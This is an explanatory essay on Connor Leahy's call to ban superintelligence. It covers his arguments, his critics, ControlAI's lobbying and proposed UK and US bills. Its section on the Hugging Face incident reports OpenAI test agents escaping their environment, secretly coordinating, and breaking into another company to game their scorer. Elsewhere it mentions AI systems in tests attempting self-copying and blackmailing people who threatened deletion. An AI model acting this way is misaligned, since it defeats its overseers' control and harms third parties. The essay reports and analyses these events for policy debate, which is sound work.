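# Connor Leahy's call to ban the development of superintelligence

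## Who Connor Leahy is and why he wants superintelligence banned

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner who wants governments to make it illegal to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks. He asks each country to ban it within its borders and to negotiate an international agreement that would ban it everywhere.

The ban would not affect most AI. Leahy expects real benefits from AI that people understand and control. He objects only to superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control and which several large companies are openly trying to build.

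### From open models to ControlAI

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld from the public the full version of GPT-2, its new language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more). Leahy, then a student, built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. The group published a training dataset, The Pile, in December 2020, followed by the models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX in February 2022. GPT-J was the largest open-source model of the GPT-3 type when it was released. All three models had open weights, so anyone could download, run and change them.

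Leahy, who now wants a ban, says he at first saw only half of the problem. In *AI, AGI, tech governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*, a Technology and Security podcast interview given after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he recalls reasoning as a teenager that whoever figured out intelligence could automate science, and so solve everything else. He soon concluded that such a system would be hard to control as well as to build.

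Conjecture, the company he co-founded in March 2022 and ran as chief executive, worked on controlling AI. He says in the same interview that it aimed to build useful systems "that do what you want and nothing else", a problem the wider field calls alignment. He was already spending much of his time on policy because he thought the problem was social and political as well as technical. Elsewhere he has said more harshly that no amount of alignment research matters as long as nothing stops reckless developers. In March 2026 he announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, as its US Director. ControlAI's front page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with a demand to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and so prevent the risk of human extinction.

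### What he means by superintelligence

Leahy gave his fullest definition of superintelligence in December 2025, to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* records him describing it as AI that is "more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks", in every relevant domain, and "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control".

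The last clause makes the ability to escape human control part of what Leahy means by "superintelligence", so a system that could not escape would not count as one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the word by ability alone, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which leaves open whether people could control it. The claim that any AI with this much ability will, in practice, also be able to escape human control needs a separate argument.

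His wording has shifted a little since. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the danger lies in systems that outperform humans in all relevant domains and are not controlled by "trustworthy, democratically elected institutions", according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). This wording would cover a superintelligence that obeyed only the company that owned it, which the earlier wording might not. The difference would matter in a statute, though it hardly matters in a speech.

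Leahy's other key term is recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified beside him at the Canadian House of Commons and said one way to gauge it is to count the people a company still needs to develop AI. As that number falls, Alfour said, development could become a runaway loop that moves too fast for anyone to anticipate.

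### The argument

Leahy set out his case in *The Compendium*, which he co-wrote for readers with no technical background. Its subject is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people, together with the risk of extinction and what to do about it. He condensed the same case for the two Canadian committees. In outline it runs like this:

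1. Developers grow modern AI by training and do not write it line by line.
2. They cannot explain how the resulting systems work, and so cannot reliably steer them.
3. Companies are racing to build superintelligence, and to automate AI research in order to get there sooner.
4. Uncontrolled systems that outcompete people in science, persuasion, business and war would decide the future, and humanity would probably not survive the competition.
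5. Once an AI is good enough to build better AIs, it may already be too late to step in.
6. Nobody should therefore build superintelligence, and governments should make the attempt a crime.

Few people in the field dispute that developers make these systems by feeding vast amounts of data through enormous computing power. The product is a neural network, which Leahy asked the senators to imagine as billions and billions of numbers. Multiplying and adding those numbers in the right order produces ChatGPT, but he said scientists have not yet explained why those particular numbers give that result. He likes to cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who estimated that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work, though Leahy thinks that figure is too high.

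People can sometimes steer an outcome without understanding the mechanism behind it, as they did when they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing genetics. Leahy answers that the standard should be higher where a failure could kill everyone, and he uses nuclear power as his model. A reactor's designer writes a detailed case for why the reactor is safe, and the regulator reviews it before anyone starts building. Leahy told the Senate of Canada committee that nobody would even know how to write such a case for superintelligence.

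The race is the easiest premise to document. Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all publicly said they are building superintelligence. Anthropic prefers to speak of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The companies' reasons for hurrying are less certain, but the premise doesn't depend on them. Leahy told both committees that, in his opinion, the companies want to finish before legislators wake up. In the earlier interview for Technology and Security, he cited investors who reward growth over profit and a near-religious hope among some founders that AGI will cure every disease and let them live forever.

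Leahy's argument depends much more on the claim that such systems would take control of the future from humans. He usually illustrates this by comparing humans with chimpanzees. An observer a few hundred thousand years ago would have seen our ancestors as slightly odd chimps and predicted, at most, better rock-throwing. Yet a brain about three times the size led to nuclear weapons and moon landings. Computers also run faster than brains, and anyone can copy a trained system perfectly, as often as the hardware allows. The analogy shows that a modest-looking gain in intelligence can have enormous effects, but not that the present way of building AI will deliver that gain, as Leahy grants. He said that some unknown barrier could stop progress next year, but that the sensible default is to expect it to continue.

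Leahy expects people to send millions or billions of AIs into the world with different tasks and configurations. He thinks these AIs will compete with one another for resources and for political and military control, rather than one machine seizing power. He expects forces to emerge from that chaos whose goals may be very simple, or very hard for humans to understand. When Senator Donna Dasko asked him what a system without human goals such as wealth or prestige would want, he replied that nobody knows. Dasko also asked how an AI could gain political control of a democracy, and he answered that it could use mass persuasion. Intelligence officers are expensive to train, so no state can assign one to every citizen, but a single AI with an officer's skill could run in a million copies, each befriending, bribing or blackmailing a different person.

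This version of the argument assumes both that people will release very capable systems in great numbers and that the laws and institutions that restrain competition among people and firms will not restrain competition among these systems. It does not require malice or a sudden awakening. Leahy supports the first assumption by pointing to the companies' behaviour. He supports the second mainly by saying that it is hard to imagine a world full of uncontrolled superintelligent rivals turning out well, which is plausible but does not prove the point.

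He told the senators in April 2026 that experts in industry and academia widely expect the first superintelligence within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, and that few experts still think it is more than ten years away. By August he was giving a shorter estimate of his own. He expected the situation to turn catastrophic in two to three years and was unsure whether the point of no return had already passed, according to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, a summary of an interview (Ashby, 2026).

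Leahy relies on the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 to show how serious the risk is. He signed it two months after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their signatures are good evidence that the fear is not a fringe belief, but they don't show support for a ban, since the statement proposes no policy and three of its best-known signatories run companies that Leahy wants to stop.

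### Whether control can keep up

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, rejects the argument on two grounds. He thinks machines of human-level intelligence are years away because language models lack basic abilities such as understanding the physical world. He also thinks such machines will not want to dominate anyone, because humans evolved that drive as social animals and intelligence alone does not produce it.

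Forecasts have moved against the first ground. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, now sees a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. The point about drives is better, but it applies to a cruder argument than Leahy's, since he does not claim that machines lust for power. He points to tests in which AI systems have tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers, or blackmail people who threatened to delete them, although nobody programmed them to do so. A system that pursues an ordinary task hard enough may seek resources and freedom from interference because they help with the task, without any human-like drive. How often more capable systems would do this, and how far they would go, is still a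 matter of judgement.

Another reply accepts the danger but denies that a ban is the only way to avoid it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful versions in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Developers can test an AI only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave in situations where it could do unlimited harm and they might not get a second chance. Carlsmith's plan for dealing with this has four stages. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions reliably in the safe situations. They then establish that it isn't behaving well only because it is being tested. Next they study how conduct learned in one setting carries over to another, until they can predict what the AI will do in the dangerous situations. Last, they make sure that the instructions it follows there rule out any attempt to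 seize power. The plan doesn't require a complete theory of neural networks. Evidence can come from behavioural experiments and from tools that partly reveal a network's internal workings, and each new generation of models gives researchers something better to study. Carlsmith describes how people could solve the problem but doesn't promise that they will.

Although his slogans may suggest otherwise, Leahy said in the Technology and Security interview that controlling superintelligence is possible in theory and that no law of physics prevents it. He compared it with the mathematically verified software that the US military commissioned for helicopters. That software worked, but by his account it took something like a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars. He thinks people could do the same for AI, but won't while they are racing to build it. He told the senators that generations of the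 greatest scientists could make a lot of progress, and that regulation would give academics and companies a reason to try. He is dismissive of shortcuts. When a senator raised Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's idea that developers might give AI something like a maternal instinct, Leahy agreed with her that it sounded like science fiction.

Leahy and Carlsmith differ mainly over time and incentives. Most of Carlsmith's programme could go ahead under a ban, because its first three stages need only models well below superintelligence. The plan Christiano describes conflicts directly with Leahy's. Christiano expects better graders (the programs that score an AI's work during training) to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing the task properly. Beyond that, by Patel's account, he thinks no single current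 approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the answer themselves during recursive self-improvement, when they are rapidly improving one another, but Leahy says it may already be too late by that stage. If someone as well placed as Christiano has no more definite plan, Leahy's claim that adequate methods do not exist today seems right. His further claim, that they will not exist in time, depends on how fast safety research advances compared with research on AI capabilities, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

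### The Hugging Face incident

Leahy has had a concrete case to point to since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools.) Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had designed and carried out, and said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test.

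Leahy gives the same account. In Ashby's summary, he says that the AI struggled with its test and apparently concluded that stealing the answers from another company would be easier. He attributes such conduct to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, much as a trainer conditions a dog. Systems trained this way, he argues, will lie, cheat and manipulate to get the reward and care about nothing else. He calls superintelligence an adversary rather than a weapon or tool, and so argues that any nation that built it would be destroying itself.

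A fuller account of the motive came out on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one was from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answer keys seems to have been secondary.

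The correction leaves Leahy's broader point intact and in one respect strengthens it. An agent that steals answers is still seeking the solution to its task, but these agents had largely given up on solutions and were targeting the score itself, as his account of reinforcement learning predicts. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in quickly, and Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task when they did so. This is very clear evidence for the premise that developers cannot reliably steer the systems they have now.

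Other details fit Leahy's account less well. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, although many of these agents had little left to lose. The investigators attributed the agents' readiness to join partly to a general inclination to help their peers, which is hard to reconcile with systems that pursue only reward. The agents also mostly cooperated when they found one another, which complicates his forecast of millions of competing AIs, though cooperation may make them harder to control than competition would.

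Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue is the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argued that every company should rethink how it secures its agents. Better security might well have stopped the July attack. Leahy can accept that and still ask how long such measures would hold against a system more capable than their designers.

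The July attack doesn't settle that, because the agents were nowhere near superintelligent. They wanted a passing score, and the investigators found no sign that they tampered with their records to deceive humans. In every case the investigators saw, the target was the automatic scorer. Researchers could read much of the agents' reasoning afterwards, but there was so much of it that they had to do a large part of the analysis with AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents' part in it ended with their runs, whereas Leahy's case concerns a system that nobody could switch off that way.

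## From the 2023 pause letter to the campaign for a ban

In March 2023 Leahy was asking for a pause. A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Leahy, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter also recommended regulation, independent audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power. The pause was only a request to companies, which faced no penalty for refusing.

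No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. A year later, FLI observed that instead of pausing, the industry had invested heavily in infrastructure for larger models. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, thought the letter too weak and wanted an indefinite halt. Leahy moved in the same direction. Around the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023, he worked with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause AGI development. The campaign turned to governments because they could force the companies to stop, and the companies had shown that they would not stop when asked.

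### Asking for less than one wants

Leahy also argued with people who shared his fears. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), he and Gabriel Alfour, who signed as "Gabe", describe an argument they kept hearing from AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but was infeasible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose credibility on smaller matters. They concluded that it was wiser to ask for what was feasible and say little about the rest.

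Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating. People had often told them that their view was a minority one even among those worried about AI, and they blamed this on colleagues who privately wanted a halt but publicly endorsed something milder. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Dario Amodei had used such policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour argue that a halt is infeasible partly because the people best placed to ask for one keep calling it infeasible. The essay proposes that AI safety organisations and laboratory staff who believe there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die should say so publicly, and then agree on a plan.

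The best replies came from readers of the forum where the essay appeared. One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20. Another, who works in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement had achieved much without compromise, and added that high stakes do not change which tactics work. A third asked whether most people at the organisations held the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. If they did not, the essay's standard would lead readers to suspect deceit where there was only honest disagreement.

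The charge of lying is too broad, as the wage example shows, but it was partly based on real conduct. One commenter recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023 at which a senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, he spoke of "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction.

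### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

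The 2025 statement is stricter than the 2023 letter about duration. The letter's pause would have ended after six months whatever scientists had learned, whereas the prohibition would last until both conditions were met. But the statement is much narrower, because the letter would have stopped work on every model above GPT-4, a level that ordinary commercial systems passed long ago, and the statement doesn't restrict those systems. Russell, who signed both, said the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as a statement of principle and expected any reasonable version to barely affect AI development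 for the next few years.

That narrowness probably helped to attract signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also means that signing does not commit anyone to Leahy's version of the ban. He similarly argued to the Canadian senators that a ban is needed because there is no scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, but his recommendation did not include conditions for lifting it.

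FLI published a poll of American adults with the statement. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The poll also found that 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% favoured the present course of fast, unregulated development. Based on the last figure, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show that, because people who did not favour unregulated development may not oppose superintelligence, or may have no view on it.

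### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI has put most of its effort into persuading legislators. Its staff draft policies, brief lawmakers, officials and journalists one at a time, and ask each of them to take a public position. They also give the public a simple tool for writing to their representatives and argue for a ban in the press, as ControlAI's founder did in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

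*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, is the fullest account of the British campaign. In December 2024 about three advisers began to contact parliamentarians without any introductions. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians briefed who were not already supporters, about 48.5% signed. British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, but these produced perhaps only five to ten signatories. lgonza's group works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff founded it, so the favourable comparisons with other campaigns deserve some caution. The closest comparison is with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, though it also asked them to back a specific bill.

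The 125 lawmakers signed the UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not ask for a ban, so a lawmaker who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. Leahy described the request correctly to the Senate of Canada committee in April 2026, when he said that colleagues had built a coalition calling for binding regulation. His description of the coalition as "over 100 members of Parliament" was less exact, because about half of the Westminster signatories sit in the House of Lords and other signatories belong to the devolved bodies.

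On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, in the House of Commons. Its first stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued, as Leahy does, that superintelligence would be an adversary and not a weapon. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, and according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by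 campaign group* (2026), MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

This sequence is the closest thing to a test of the argument in *Lying is Cowardice*, and it favours the critics on tactics. ControlAI first asked lawmakers for less than it wanted. The smaller request won allies, and at least one of them, the Labour MP John McDonnell, later signed the September letter. Sobel is pursuing both a ban and general regulation. Six days after introducing the ban, he presented a report as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), asks for general AI legislation and a single regulator.

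The campaign did, however, follow the essay's rule on candour. The web page that asks for binding regulation also invites lawmakers to introduce ControlAI's own bill, so readers can see that the smaller request is not the whole aim. The reader who gave the minimum-wage example said an honest campaigner should do this. It is hard to say how much of the later support came from this patient recruiting, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the May count and the September letter, and the attack may have persuaded more people than any briefing. Neither request has yet produced a British law.

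In Canada, ControlAI asked for a prohibition from the start. One staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the campaign that opened in June 2026 asks the Canadian government to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Liberals, Conservatives and senators as supporters, including the former environment minister Steven Guilbeault. They back a prohibition by treaty, which would not by itself change Canadian law.

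Leahy leads ControlAI's work in the United States. The group counts more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Most of these must have been with staff, because lgonza earlier reported meetings with 18 members and with aides in more than 90 offices over about nine months. These figures don't show how many of the people briefed agreed with ControlAI.

| Country | Latest count | What they back |
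|---|---|---|
| UK | 125 parliamentarians, May 2026 | Binding regulation |
| UK | More than 70 MPs and peers, September 2026 | Prohibition, through Sobel's bill and a treaty |
| Canada | 13 named supporters, one signing for all Bloc Québécois MPs | Prohibition by international agreement |
| US | More than 100 briefings of members and staff | No position implied |
| US | More than 195,000 messages from constituents | Legislation to prohibit superintelligence |

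### Whether ignorance is the main obstacle

When a Canadian senator asked whether anyone in the world was taking up these ideas, Leahy answered that the "number-one bottleneck" is that most people have never heard of the problem. In his experience, American lawmakers of both parties do not disagree once they hear about it.

ControlAI's British results support about half of this claim. Nearly one in two unconvinced politicians signed after a briefing, a high rate for such a strange subject. But the rest did not sign, even though the statement asked only for regulation. Some of them may avoid signing things in general. On the other hand, politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who refuse, so the rate among all lawmakers would be lower.

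Many people who know the argument well reject its conclusion. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium at the request of Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, whom ControlAI had helped to prepare. Lord Tarassenko set out the competing expert views on how near superintelligence is and said he had consulted colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. He concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable, and preferred a commission on the ethics of the technology and possible legal powers to test models (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and would probably obstruct others. Lord Stevenson opposed any suppression of superintelligence, arguing that the urge to discover is part of human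 nature.

Leahy met similar resistance in Ottawa. Senator Duncan Wilson told him that it was already too late to contain the technology, and that restricting companies in one country would push them into another. Senator Paula Simons declined to question him because, she said, she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Emily Laidlaw, the law professor who testified beside him, found his account terrifying and agreed that some kinds of AI should be off limits, but she did not expect governments to co-ordinate on the scale his proposal requires.

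In Washington, people who already know about the problem disagree more deeply. Transformer reported in October 2025 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had dismissed the existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Congressman Ted Lieu accepts the danger and had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its British campaign. Yet after the Hugging Face attack he proposed outside audits and a kill switch, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from his office.

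Neville-Jones's objection is the most serious of these, because she accepts nearly all of Leahy's case except the timing. A ban that the American government opposes will not happen soon, and fear of losing to China gives that government a reason to keep opposing it. But her objection depends on who holds office and what they believe, and both can change. Hunt reminded the Lords that the superpowers agreed to cut nuclear weapons in the 1980s despite great hostility. He also cited Britain's rule against experiments on human embryos older than 14 days, which Baroness Warnock proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. American politics has moved further than most people expected in 2023. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed an American ban, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described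 calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. A ban is still out of reach, but that is weak evidence about what governments would accept after another serious incident.

Burnham's position is the hardest for Leahy to attribute to ignorance. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", where it could improve itself in ways people might be unable to control. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also had the AI Security Institute publish a letter it had sent him. In the letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the institute's directors warned that nobody can yet show that today's safety methods would work on much stronger models. The institute also warned that proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way, which is one of Leahy's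 reasons for acting early.

Burnham took up the September letter's suggestion of using the G20, but for a different purpose. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. It contains no prohibition. The first guardrail requires that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. If Leahy is right that nobody can meet that requirement for superintelligence, a government that enforced it would have to forbid superintelligence anyway. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion, though probably not because he lacks information about the risk.

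## What the ban would cover, and whether limits on computing power can hold

Almost everything a company needs to build superintelligence is also useful for something else. The same chips can train a chatbot, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, or a system that takes over AI research from its makers. Leahy and Alfour therefore distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, meaning any tool, technique, equipment or resource that is critical to building it. Their article focuses on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) and on AI models already in circulation.

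They want each country to ban superintelligence immediately, even if no other country does. But they think a country should limit precursors only through a conditional agreement, a treaty whose limits take effect once enough countries have joined.

Leahy thinks nobody could control superintelligence, so a country that renounces it loses nothing it could have used. But its precursors are valuable. Leahy and Alfour cite the use of AI in the war in Ukraine and in the American conflict with Iran, as well as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which they describe as superhuman at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. A country that gave up such things on its own would be weaker, and its rivals would have no reason to follow.

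### The dispute over data centres

Leahy and Alfour apply this rule to proposals to ban new data centres in the United States. They oppose such a ban, arguing that it would weaken the country without preventing superintelligence. Companies that could not build more data centres would spend the money on better algorithms, which Leahy and Alfour say have mattered about as much to past progress as larger scale. Companies could also run increasingly capable models in the data centres they already own, or build new ones in the United Arab Emirates or China. Leahy and Alfour cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once suggested that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers against one another. An American ban would also not apply to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which openly pursues superintelligence.

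This is a good case against relying on a data-centre ban to prevent superintelligence, but the best-known American proposal had other aims too. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would have stopped construction only until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In the office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, co-sponsor Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The bill would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. That partly answers the point about moving abroad, though it would not have covered chips already there.

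Leahy and Alfour also call the ban "unilateral disarmament", but their own evidence somewhat weakens this criticism. They complain that Chinese companies copy American models by training on their outputs, that American laboratories publish important techniques, and that poor security exposes the rest. If they are right, slower progress in America would also slow China down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* draws the same conclusion, and recommends starting with domestic limits and extending them abroad later. The United States might still lose some of its lead. How much depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying, which Leahy and Alfour don't estimate.

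### Whether a country can ban only the finished product

If Leahy is right that the time to step in may pass before superintelligence exists, a law that applied only to the finished system could take effect too late. On his account, nobody could seize a superintelligence the way police seize an illegal weapon.

A legislature could instead punish the attempt to build superintelligence. The companies have made this easier by announcing that superintelligence is their goal. But a company could drop the word and carry on with the same work, and a prosecutor would then need to tell a forbidden project from the next commercial model. The available signs all concern precursors to superintelligence: the amount of compute, the share of AI research that AI does, and the abilities of the company's existing models.

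So a country that bans superintelligence on its own must also limit some precursors on its own. Leahy and Alfour could accept this, confine domestic limits to those the ban strictly needs, and leave broader ones, such as limits on data centres, to a treaty. They have not said which limits would belong in which group.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar had to draw such a line in the bill they introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

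The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and immediately pause work on advanced systems. These are systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

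The bill has not become law. It had no number on the day it came out, and in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach".

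The permanent ban is the kind of national law Leahy asks for. The pause conflicts with his and Alfour's rule, because it would limit a precursor in one country without waiting for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause for this reason. Under the bill, the new department would have to seek international agreements, but the pause would not depend on them.

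The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than Leahy does. His definition covers only systems that are more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and can act beyond human control. Under the bill, a system would count if it either outperformed humans or could overpower them. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar set the performance test at matching or exceeding humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the test in the later text as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

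The early wording might have outlawed a product that had just gone on sale. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If he was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, since that is roughly what AGI means.

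The later wording is stricter, but it does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. The best models of late 2026 probably outperform a typical adult at most kinds of written work, but probably not the leading specialist in every field, so a court could decide either way. Leahy's "all humans" removes that doubt, but his "all relevant cognitive tasks" could make the definition too narrow. A system might be able to take over a country and still fail at some task, which a defence lawyer could cite to argue that the system is not covered.

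The bill's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This avoids the comparison with humans, but no regulator could check it directly, because only the disaster itself would show conclusively that a system met the test. Expert forecasts such as Christiano's would not solve this problem, since a court can't convict anyone on a forecast.

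Perhaps for this reason, the sponsors also list "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They use "precursor" for traits of a system, whereas Leahy and Alfour use it for what goes into building one. The traits include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar spoke of a ban on systems that show these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference is large because almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie, so a ban on every system able to deceive people would cover most commercial models now in use.

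### How a compute cap works

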